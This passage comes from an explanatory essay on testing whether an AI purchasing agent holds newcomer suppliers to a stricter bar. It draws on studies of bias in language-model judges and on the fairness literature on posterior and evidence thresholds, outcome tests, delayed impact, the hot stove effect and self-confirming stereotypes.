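An agent's own earlier choice doesn't justify a lower bar if the agent knew nothing then that it doesn't know now. In that case, the evaluator doesn't need to calculate how large a shift in the bar is justified, because any shift is bias.

Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and University College London, ran this test by showing or hiding a model's first answer to questions about the latitude of cities. They counted changes of mind and also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. When no advice followed the first answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer was almost exactly right if the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it was visible. Seeing its own choice raised the model's estimate that the choice was right, which suggests an inflated probability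 and not only a lower posterior bar.

In an easier task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the experimenters sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and the correct answer in 8.8%, so it was not just copying what it was shown. It was much less likely to stick with an earlier choice when the question was easy and the choice plainly wrong, which means an evaluator who tests only clear cases may miss the bias.

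Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, advice against that answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, this overreaction largely cancelled Gemma's bias toward its own answer, and its confidence after opposing advice was only 0.09 too high. A purchasing agent with the same two faults would look nearly unbiased on any bid that came with a bad reference, so its bias toward the old supplier would show only on bids without one.

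An earlier choice can also change how an agent reads the evidence. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), tested 19 models on pairs of candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. One agent chose a candidate. A second agent was told the decision and interpreted both candidates' neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (hostile) to +5 (favourable). All 19 models read the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, and most read the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably.

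The same bias appeared in 284 people, most of whom had or were studying for a university degree. Their average scores were 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the one they had rejected, and many of the models were less biased than that. When the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen by you" instead of just "was chosen", the gap between the scores for chosen and rejected candidates grew from 3.9 to 5.8.

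In a separate memory test, 17 models had to recall which option each feature belonged to. Within a model family, larger models usually showed less bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

Zhuang and colleagues measured the tone of an interpretation, not a decision, so their results can't be converted into a criterion. But the researchers describe one way a bar can fall. Suppose a bid says that the goods will arrive "in several shipments". An agent might read this as flexibility if the bid comes from its old supplier, and as disorganisation if it comes from a new one. If it reads every vague detail that way, all of the old supplier's bids gain about the same amount, and c falls just as it would if the agent had lowered its bar. To find out whether this is happening, the evaluator can ask the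 agent to rate such details one at a time, without asking for a decision.

The record is often a score from an earlier evaluation that the software left in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models rated texts lower when they saw such a score, by 0.03 to 0.71 points on average. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

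All the prior scores were fails, so the experiment shows that an unfavourable record raises the bar but doesn't test whether a favourable one lowers it. Testing for favouritism would require scores on both sides of the pass mark. The same design would work with a count of other agents' recommendations, which can also sway an agent. The prompts with a score also included an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole effect. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 reacted similarly to prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so whether the prior score was a fail seems to have mattered more there than how low it was.

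Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing a label, but only 11% when it saw the wrong label. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers deliberately showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

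GPT-4.1 may have been right to give the labels some weight. When it judged the 441 messages afresh, it was right on 215, and the old classifier had been right on 219. A label from a judge about as accurate as GPT-4.1 deserves real weight, at least if the two don't make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, those 219 messages would also have carried correct labels, which might have helped. The experiment shows that the labels influenced GPT-4.1's judgments, but not that it gave them too much weight. To establish that, an evaluator has to know how often the earlier verdicts are right.

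An instruction to disregard the record does not guarantee an independent judgement either. With such a warning, the deliberately wrong labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the marketing messages. But when it rated a summary, a failing score influenced it about as much with the same warning as without it, and telling it to reason step by step increased that influence.

### Ruling out general drift

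An agent's bar can also drift for all suppliers during a session. This looks like favouritism if the agent judges old and new suppliers at different times. Many firms sort bids by number of past orders, so the agent reaches newcomers last, when the conversation already contains a long run of approvals.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured this kind of drift, the "accumulated message effect", in twelve models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. Depending on the conversation, the earlier answers were nine in ten "yes", nine in ten "no", or balanced. Over 84,088 calls, the average shift was about 11 percentage points after mostly "no" answers, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly "yes" ones.

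For evaluators, the most important result is that earlier verdicts can shift an agent's bar almost as much when they are balanced as when they are one-sided. An even mix of approvals and refusals is therefore not enough to keep the bar where it would be in a new conversation.

The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes the overall drift as a move towards "no", but by his definition of the score, the figures for negative and balanced histories mean that "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review, the probability of "yes" also rose after negative and positive histories alike. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, an evaluator should measure which way a particular agent drifts rather than assume that it becomes stricter.

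Temkit also found that five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty, so an evaluator can test for drift without long conversations. The effect was roughly twice as large on questions the model had answered inconsistently when asked in a new conversation as on those it had always answered the same way. Close cases are therefore the most prone to drift, although they also best reveal a lower bar for old suppliers.

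Older research found that good early items can make later ones look worse. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate how relevant a batch of passages was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The later passages, all with a true rating of 2, were the same whether they followed highly relevant passages or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2 13B generally rated them lower after the highly relevant passages, an effect known as threshold priming. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average rating was 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones.

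Threshold priming did not occur in every case. Llama 2 70B showed the opposite tendency with eight early passages, and GPT-4o rated the later passages slightly higher after four good ones for a query about Medicare and mechanical ventilation. The models are old, and the task differs from Temkit's because the earlier passages came in the same prompt, without verdicts. Still, the two experiments suggest that a run of good bids from old suppliers could help or harm the newcomers judged after them.

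The basic test runs every bid in a new conversation to remove both effects. If the agent works through bids in batches when in use, the evaluator also needs to test it that way, running the same bids in random order so that each record appears equally often early and late. Drift moves the criterion for both records together, whereas favouritism keeps the two criteria apart at every position. If the gap in c is about the same in batches as in new conversations, drift is not causing it. If a gap appears only when the bids are in the firm's usual order, the order is the cause, and the agent may have no preference for its old suppliers.

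## Judging whether unequal bars are fair

When suppliers have different priors, an agent that holds them to the same posterior bar has to hold them to different evidence bars, and vice versa. Anyone who objects to unequal bars therefore has to specify which bar they mean.

Suppose the two suppliers have priors of 0.8 and 0.2, d' is 1.5, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the firm gets as many bids from newcomers as from established suppliers, the best single evidence bar is 0.75. Evidence at exactly that level is equally common among good and bad suppliers, so it leaves the prior unchanged. The agent can therefore accept a newcomer with a 21% chance of being good, whose evidence is just above the bar, and reject an established supplier with a 79% chance, whose evidence is just below it.

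| | Established, one posterior bar | Newcomer, one posterior bar | Established, one evidence bar | Newcomer, one evidence bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior bar | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Evidence bar | −0.17 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Good suppliers accepted | 95% | 43% | 77% | 77% |
| Bad suppliers accepted | 57% | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| Accepted suppliers that turn out good | 87% | 70% | 93% | 46% |
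| Wrong decisions | 15% | 15% | 23% | 23% |

Researchers use the word "discrimination" for both kinds of inequality. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, describe an employer who sees each applicant's test score and gender, and call it discrimination if men and women need different scores. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, study police searches of cars, and call it discrimination if officers require different probabilities of finding contraband for different groups. An agent that applies the same posterior bar to every option discriminates against newcomers in the first sense but not the second.

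### The case for one posterior bar

The best-known argument for a single posterior bar comes from criminal justice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies the decision to detain or release a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant has an expected benefit of p − c, so the total benefit is highest if judges detain everyone whose risk is at least c and nobody else, regardless of group. For suppliers, the equivalent rule is to accept every bid whose chance of turning out well reaches the posterior bar.

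They then worked out the best rule under three common fairness constraints. The first requires equal detention rates across groups. The second requires equal detention rates only among people who are alike on some legitimate factor, such as prior convictions. The third requires equal false positive rates, meaning equal detention rates among people who would not have committed a violent crime. Under each constraint, the best rule still detains people above a risk cutoff, but the cutoff differs by group. For example, if judges must detain the same share of each group, they do best to detain the riskiest people in each, and the least risky person detained will be at a different risk in one group than in the other.

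The researchers estimated the effects of these constraints using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for rules that detain 30% of them. Requiring equal detention rates would have led to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants than the single cutoff, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single cutoff. But the single cutoff would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

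The result assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that only immediate costs and benefits count. It also assumes that one violent crime is as costly as another, and one detention as costly as another, although the researchers say that relaxing this would not much affect the result. They also assume that every level of risk occurs in the population, which makes the best rule unique. A fixed number of places doesn't change the conclusion, because the single cutoff moves to the point where the places run out.

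*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018; expanded by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) states more carefully where the argument applies. It applies most clearly to decisions like diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on what counts as a good result and testing one patient takes nothing from another. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, doctors would need cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans, and would pass over some Asian Americans at higher risk than White Americans they tested. The 2023 version proves that for almost any set of risk distributions, the best rule equalises neither selection rates nor false positive rates.

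Choosing suppliers is a less clear case than screening for diabetes. A firm that accepts a newcomer's bid also learns something that helps it judge later bids, and p − c does not include that benefit.

### Why the usual criteria conflict

In the table, neither rule gives established suppliers and newcomers both equal error rates and equal success rates once accepted. No other pair of bars would do so either. Let H be the share of good suppliers that the agent accepts and F the share of bad ones. Of all the suppliers in a group, p × H are good and accepted, and (1 − p) × F are bad and accepted. The odds that an accepted supplier turns out good are therefore:

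**[p/(1−p)] × H/F**

If H and F are the same for both groups, these odds differ by the same factor as the prior odds, here 16. With one evidence bar, they are 13.7 to 1 for established suppliers (93%) and 0.85 to 1 for newcomers (46%). Equal error rates therefore conflict with equally reliable acceptances unless the base rates are equal or the agent never accepts a bad supplier. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed the same conflict in tools for predicting reoffending.

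*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. It considered three conditions: scores are *calibrated* within each group, so that 70% of the suppliers with a score of 70% turn out good; good suppliers have the same average score in both groups; and bad suppliers have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

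A short derivation shows why. Let a be the average score of a group's good suppliers, b the average score of its bad suppliers, and p its base rate. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, or b = p(1 − a + b). If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, this holds for both only when 1 − a + b = 0. Then b = 0 and a = 1, which is perfect prediction.

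In the supplier example, an agent with exactly the right probabilities gives good established suppliers an average score of 86% and good newcomers 45%. The newcomers are just as good, but their bids alone aren't enough to show it. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

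These results bear on the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both findings were correct, but neither alone shows whether the courts used the same posterior bar for everyone.

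### Why success rates mislead

An evaluator who has only the firm's logs might compare how often accepted bids from favoured and other bidders turn out well. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* for lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than white ones, lenders have probably held them to a higher standard.

The outcome test gives the wrong answer in the supplier example. The agent requires the same 50% posterior probability of being good from established suppliers and newcomers. Yet 87% of the established suppliers it accepts turn out good, compared with 70% of the newcomers, which suggests that newcomers faced a lower bar. Comparing acceptance rates misleads in the opposite direction, because the agent accepts 88% of established suppliers and 12% of newcomers.

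A success rate averages all accepted bids, including those too far above the bar for it to make a difference. Established suppliers start at 80%, so most of their accepted bids are well above the 50% bar, while more of the newcomers' accepted bids only just clear it. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*, because the average includes bids away from the margin.

Simoiu and colleagues developed the *threshold test* to estimate the bars themselves. They modelled each traffic stop in three steps:

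1. The officer sees signs that give the driver some probability of carrying contraband. These probabilities have a different average and spread for each race and police department.
2. The officer searches the car if the probability is above a bar, which can also differ by race and department.
3. The search finds contraband with that probability.

A computer then estimates which averages, spreads and bars best explain the actual rates of searches and finds. The test needs outcomes only for searched cars, so it suits a firm that sees deliveries only from suppliers it accepted.

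Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They estimated that officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least about 15%, compared with 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% compared with 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave a lower bar for black drivers (6% compared with 9%). The researchers found the threshold test's result more plausible, partly because the outcome test showed bias against Hispanic drivers there and because earlier research on traffic stops made a strong bias against white drivers unlikely.

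The test must estimate three unknowns for each race and department from only two observed rates. To make this possible, the researchers assumed that the averages and spreads combine one effect for race with another for department. Even then, there are fewer unknowns than observed rates only if there are at least three groups, and with exactly three groups there must be at least five departments. An evaluator who sorts suppliers only into old and new would therefore have too little data, however many departments the firm has. Sorting them into three groups by length of record could help. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that carrying out the test takes considerable statistical knowledge.

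An evaluator can usually test an AI agent in a better way, by giving it the same bid with another supplier's record. This isn't possible with traffic stops, because nobody can stage the same stop with a driver of another race.

### Testing equal posterior bars and equal evidence bars

Equal posterior bars lead to the fewest mistakes, but they are only as fair as the probabilities behind them. Suppose the agent doesn't read newcomers' bids and gives each newcomer a 20% chance of being good, because 20% of newcomers turn out good. These scores are calibrated and the posterior bar is the same for everyone, yet the agent rejects every newcomer if the bar is above 20%. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues compare this kind of strategy to *redlining*, refusing loans to creditworthy people because of their neighbourhood. An evaluator should also check that the agent reads newcomers' bids as carefully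 as old suppliers' bids, for example by comparing d' for the two groups.

The posterior bar also depends on whose losses count. It is 50% because the firm considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, but a good supplier also loses when the agent rejects it. If its loss equals the firm's, rejecting a good supplier does twice as much harm as accepting a bad one, and the posterior bar falls to one in three. The agent then accepts 61% of good newcomers instead of 43%, and still uses the same posterior bar for everyone.

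Equal evidence bars are appealing for a different reason. The agent judges every supplier on its present bid, so a good newcomer has the same chance as a good established supplier. A firm can do this by hiding suppliers' past records from the agent. But the agent then makes about 50% more mistakes, and more than half of the newcomers it accepts turn out badly. It also rejects 23% of good established suppliers instead of 5%, which is hard to defend when they earned their records by delivering on time.

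Ignoring a difference can also hurt the group it was meant to protect. In the diabetes example, Asian patients have a higher risk than White patients of the same age and weight. If doctors leave race out of the estimate, a nominal cutoff of 1.5% works like a cutoff of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Hiding the record helps newcomers only because their base rate is lower. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the legal, political and social benefits of leaving out such information can sometimes outweigh the harm.

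### Choosing bars for their later effects

A third position is to set the bars according to what acceptance does to people afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for bank loans. A borrower who repays gains a better credit score, while one who defaults ends up with a worse one. The average change in a group's score is:

**Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)**

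Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those who get a loan. As the bank lends to more of the group, the change in the group's average score first rises, then falls, and can become negative once too many borrowers default.

The same calculation applies to newcomers. Suppose a good order adds three points to a newcomer's standing with other buyers and a bad one takes off one point. Accepting a newcomer then raises its standing on average if the order has more than a 25% chance of being good, whereas the firm's own bar is 50%.

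| Rule for newcomers | Newcomers accepted | Average change in standing per bid | Firm's wrong decisions on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's posterior bar of 50% | 12% | +0.22 | 15% |
| Posterior bar of 25% | 28% | +0.29 | 20% |
| Same evidence bar as established suppliers (0.75) | 34% | +0.28 | 23% |
| Same acceptance rate as established suppliers | 88% | −0.08 | 68% |

Equal acceptance rates would leave newcomers worse off as a group, because so many of them would botch an order. Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen when the disadvantaged group is small, since a bank then keeps the common rate close to the one that suits the larger group. They also studied *equal opportunity*, which means accepting the same share of those who would succeed in each group. Either rule can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under equal opportunity, the bank may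 even make fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than if it only maximised profit. Maximising profit never lowers the average score in their model, but only because they assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also helps the borrower on average.

They propose instead raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while limiting the institution's loss. For the supplier firm, that means setting the posterior bar for newcomers between 25% and 50%, depending on how many extra mistakes it can tolerate. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly proposes training classifiers to be as accurate as possible within limits on delayed impact.

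This position depends on knowing how acceptance affects newcomers. If a bad order hurt a newcomer as much as a good one helped it, the best bar for newcomers would be 50%, the same as the firm's. Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round of decisions, assumes that rejection doesn't change the average score, and leaves out anything the institution learns by accepting someone. It can therefore justify a lower bar by the benefit to newcomers, but not by what the firm would learn from accepting them.

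### People, firms and products

A software library isn't owed fair treatment. If a coding agent demands more evidence for a new library than for an old one, this mainly harms the users who miss a better tool and the people who wrote that tool. Using the same posterior bar for both libraries is a sensible default. The reasons to depart from it concern later effects, such as what the agent would learn from trying the new library.

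A firm that bids for a contract has more at stake, because its owners and staff depend on the orders. But its record mostly reflects its own conduct, and it can often provide a sample or a certificate as further evidence. The purchasing agent should therefore let a newcomer offer such evidence in place of a record, at a cost in proportion to the size of the contract.

Accuracy alone does not justify a prior about job applicants. A good applicant with no track record starts with a low rating because other applicants without one did badly, which is not the applicant's fault. The law also restricts which priors an employer may use. As Patty and Penn explain, American employers may base hiring decisions on education but not on gender, even if gender is correlated with skill. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues expected courts to apply their most demanding standard of review when government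 agencies use cutoffs that differ by race.

Judging people by a record that doesn't mention race or gender can still cause legal trouble. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out many black employees and had little to do with job performance. An agent that favours applicants from well-known employers could have the same effect if working for those employers does little to predict how well someone will do the job.

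Correcting unequal results afterwards can also be unlawful. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had acted illegally when it ignored the results of promotion exams for firefighters because no black candidate had ranked high enough for the open posts. It is therefore safer for an employer to check that each kind of evidence predicts performance before the agent uses it than to adjust the bars after seeing the results.

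### When earlier decisions made the prior

All three positions look different if earlier choices shaped the prior. Suppose half of all newcomers are good, but the agent puts their prior at 0.2 because previous buyers rarely chose them. By its own figures, the agent holds everyone to a posterior bar of 50%. But a newcomer that just clears the evidence bar of 1.67 has an 80% chance of being good. The unequal evidence bars are then unjustified, and hiding the record would correctly lower the newcomer's bar to 0.75.

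Police data can contain the same kind of error. If a department sends officers where past records predict crime, the officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard such faulty outcome data as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Liu and colleagues found that an institution that underestimates a group accepts too few of the group's members, and that requiring equal acceptance rates or equal opportunity is then more likely to help.

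A low prior can also be accurate because of earlier decisions. Newcomers that never win orders can't improve by filling them. Similarly, in a model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers whom employers expect to be unqualified have less reason to acquire skills. Using one posterior bar for all groups then leads to the fewest mistakes today but preserves a gap that past buyers helped create. This is the strongest case for setting bars by their later effects. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a model by Hu and Chen in which group-specific bars encourage an under-represented group to invest in training until the different bars are no longer needed.

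To judge an agent's bars, an evaluator therefore needs to know where the agent's priors came from. If the newcomers' base rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, a posterior bar of 50% could correspond to any evidence bar from 1.67 down to 0.75. The firm's records can narrow the range of base rates only if the firm has accepted enough newcomers to see how they turn out.

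## Checking whether past decisions choose the evidence for later ones

Because feedback on suppliers is one-sided, a firm can check its estimate of newcomers only against the newcomers it accepted. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decisions being tested also determine which outcomes are known. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they see whether a defendant reoffends only if they release that defendant.

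The missing outcomes hide some mistakes much more than others. Suppose half of all suppliers are good, whether established or new, but the agent wrongly gives established suppliers a prior of 0.8 and newcomers 0.2. As before, d' is 1.5 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The agent makes about 310 mistakes per 1,000 bids from each group.

| In 1,000 bids | Established suppliers | Newcomers |
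|---|---|---|
| Bad bids accepted, which the firm finds out about | 285 | 24 |
| Good bids refused, which it does not | 24 | 285 |
| Accepted bids the agent expects to turn out well | 87% | 70% |
| Accepted bids that do turn out well | 63% | 90% |

Late deliveries will reveal the agent's leniency, but few managers would investigate the 90% success rate that its strictness towards newcomers produces. The newcomers it accepts do much better than it predicted. An evaluator can detect this if the agent recorded its probabilities and accepted enough newcomers to compare those probabilities with their results.

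### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that learning by repeating what worked is biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. With slower learning or a less reliable memory, the bias is weaker because the learner goes back to options it would otherwise have dropped, but the learner also stays longer with poor options.

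The bias arises even if the learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, as Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. For example, suppose a firm gives each new supplier two orders, then ten more if the average result was above par but only one more if it was below. For suppliers that are exactly at par, the final average is 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of them are rated below par. This happens because ten more results dilute a lucky start, but only one dilutes an unlucky start.

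A learner that follows Bayes' rule has no such bias on average. But if such learners sample more after a good start, most end up with an estimate below the average they started from, while a minority end up well above it. Updating correctly therefore doesn't protect an individual newcomer from an unlucky first order.

The effect also occurs when AI systems choose among their own ideas. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) analyses a system that repeatedly revises the software around a video-understanding model. The system tries a new direction once, continues if the result beats the current version, and otherwise rarely returns to it. The chance that it drops a direction for good is:

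**Φ((ω − Δ)/σ) × (1 − ρ)**

Here Δ is the direction's true advantage over the current version, ω is how much the current version's score overstates its quality, σ is the noise in a trial, and ρ is the chance that the system reconsiders a direction after a bad trial. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With the paper's figures (Δ = 0.65, ω = 1.01 and σ = 1.65 percentage points, and ρ = 7.6%), the system loses a real improvement 54% of the time. It would lose one 32% of the time if the current version's score were accurate. A favoured supplier can have the same unearned advantage if the firm chose it for having the best record, because the best record in a group is usually partly due to luck.

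### How long a good newcomer stays out

A good newcomer can bid again next week, so one wrong refusal may not matter much. Suppose the agent still gives the newcomer a prior of 0.2, judges each bid from scratch, and keeps no information from the bids it refuses.

| Harm from accepting a bad bid, relative to missing a good one (k) | Chance of acceptance per bid | Chance of five refusals running | Average number of bids up to the first order |
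|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 6% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 14% | 48% | 7.4 |
| 9 | 5% | 77% | 20 |

A higher bar therefore delays learning but doesn't prevent it on its own. At k = 1, the agent will probably try the newcomer within a month and start to correct its prior. At k = 9, the wait is about twenty weeks, and many suppliers would give up before then. An evaluator who finds an unduly high bar should ask how often a refused supplier can bid again and how much each bid costs the supplier.

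Exclusion can last if newcomers have no way to meet the bar. For example, a new packaging supplier can't provide references from past orders with the same firm, however good its packaging is. An agent can set such a bar without stating it by giving little weight to anything except a track record.

Exclusion also becomes much more likely when there are few orders to win. So far, the newcomer has only had to clear the bar, but if the firm gives out one order a week, the newcomer must also beat every other bidder. Against one good established supplier with a prior of 0.8, the newcomer's bid looks better about one week in ten. Against ten such suppliers, it looks best about one week in 700.

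The agent can also make exclusion last by counting past refusals against a newcomer. A refusal is some evidence of poor quality if the agent has kept nothing else from the bid. At k = 1, the agent refuses 57% of good newcomers and 95% of bad ones, so the first refusal should multiply the odds that the newcomer is good by 0.6. The bar then rises and the agent refuses almost everyone, so later refusals are weaker evidence, and by the fifth the correct multiplier is about 0.85. Even an agent that used the correct multiplier each time would refuse a good newcomer five times running in 21% of cases, compared with 6% if it didn't count past refusals. An agent that halved the odds after every refusal would permanently exclude a third of good newcomers, however often they bid.

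Keeping the evidence from refused bids has the opposite effect. A good supplier's bids are favourable evidence on average, even when no single bid clears the bar. If the agent added up this evidence, the chance of five refusals in a row at k = 4 would fall from 48% to at most 20%, assuming each bid was an independent sign of the same supplier's quality. An agent that records only "rejected, insufficient evidence" loses evidence that could have changed its later decisions.

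### When a low prior makes itself true

The newcomer in these examples is good regardless of what the agent does. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled workers who respond to the bar they expect employers to use when deciding whom to promote to a demanding job.

1. Workers decide whether to train for the job. Training costs some of them more than others, but costs have the same distribution in both groups.
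2. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test score, and promote those whose score reaches a standard, s. This is the evidence bar under another name. The higher the prior p that a member of the group is qualified, the lower the standard.
3. A worker trains if the cost is no more than the expected benefit, β(s) = w × [F₀(s) − F₁(s)]. Here w is the value of promotion, and F₀ and F₁ are the shares of unqualified and qualified workers who score below the standard.

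Let G(c) be the share of workers whose training costs at most c, and s(p) the standard that an employer with prior p chooses. A belief confirms itself when:

**p = G(β(s(p)))**

In equilibrium, an employer who expects a share p of workers to train sets a standard that leads exactly that share to train. Several values of p can meet this condition, so two identical groups can end up with different shares of trained workers.

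In an example from Coate and Loury, workers take a test and either pass, fail or get an unclear result. Suppose 70% of qualified workers pass, 80% of unqualified workers fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. Promoting an unqualified worker costs the employer 1.5 times what it gains from promoting a qualified one. Promotion is worth 0.7 to every worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employer should then promote people with unclear results if it believes at least half of their group is qualified.

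If the employer believes this, trained workers are sure of promotion and untrained ones have a 20% chance. Training is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56% of workers train and the employer is right. If the employer doesn't believe this, trained workers have a 70% chance and untrained ones have none. Training is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% train and the employer is right again. An employer that believes this about one group but not the other promotes 65% of the first and 34% of the second, though both began with the same abilities.

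An evaluator can't detect this loop by comparing the agent's probabilities with outcomes, because the probabilities are accurate. A single employer also couldn't end it by changing its own standard, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. An AI agent that buys for thousands of firms might be able to, because suppliers would know they had to meet its standard.

Forcing employers to lower the standard can preserve or strengthen the stereotype. Suppose the group with the lower prior makes up 5% of workers, and a rule requires employers to promote the same share of both groups. Employers lose least by promoting everyone in the smaller group whose result is unclear and about a fifth of those who fail. An untrained worker in that group then has a 37% chance of promotion, so training is worth only 0.44. The group's qualified share falls from 49% to 44%, so employers'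 lower expectations of it remain accurate.

As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect the rule to eliminate stereotypes if the test gives little information about who trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even at the most favourable standard. They also argue that rewarding workers directly for advancement is more reliable than making employers promote them. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, report that in models of this kind, inequality can typically persist even when employers meet their quotas.

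The same reasoning applies to a lower bar for a favoured supplier. Being good raises an established supplier's chance of acceptance by 38 percentage points with a bar of −0.17, and raises a newcomer's by the same amount with a bar of 1.67. A common bar of 0.75 would raise it by about 55 points for both, so the unequal bars weaken the reward for quality for both suppliers. Because being good helps both equally under the unequal bars, priors of 0.8 and 0.2 can't both be self-confirming in this example if costs and rewards are the same for everyone. An evaluator who finds such a gap should look for a real difference between the suppliers or a mistaken prior.

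### When too few hires leave a mistaken prior in place

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies mistaken priors about workers whose skills are fixed. In its model, firms take turns hiring one candidate each and see the candidate's skill only afterwards. They share records of all past hires and use them to estimate, separately for each group, how well visible characteristics predict skill. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill. Researchers call this rule *greedy* because it gives no weight to learning.

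The two groups are identical, but the firms don't know that. If the first few minority hires do worse than their characteristics suggested, the firms underrate later minority candidates. If they then hire only from the majority, they get no data that could correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation*.

Whether a firm keeps underrating minority candidates depends on who competes in each round. With one candidate from each group in every round, the firm corrects its mistake, because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that it hires the minority candidate anyway, and the new data improve its estimate. Over N rounds, the total loss from bad choices grows only about as fast as the square root of N, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. The firm corrects its mistake faster when candidates vary more.

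With one minority candidate against more than log₂ N majority candidates, the mistake can last through all N rounds. For 1,000 rounds, ten majority candidates are enough. The best of ten is rarely weak, so an underrated minority candidate may never be chosen. The probability of this outcome falls very slowly, if at all, as the number of rounds grows. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, perpetual underestimation was rare with equal numbers of majority and minority candidates and became more frequent as the majority grew.

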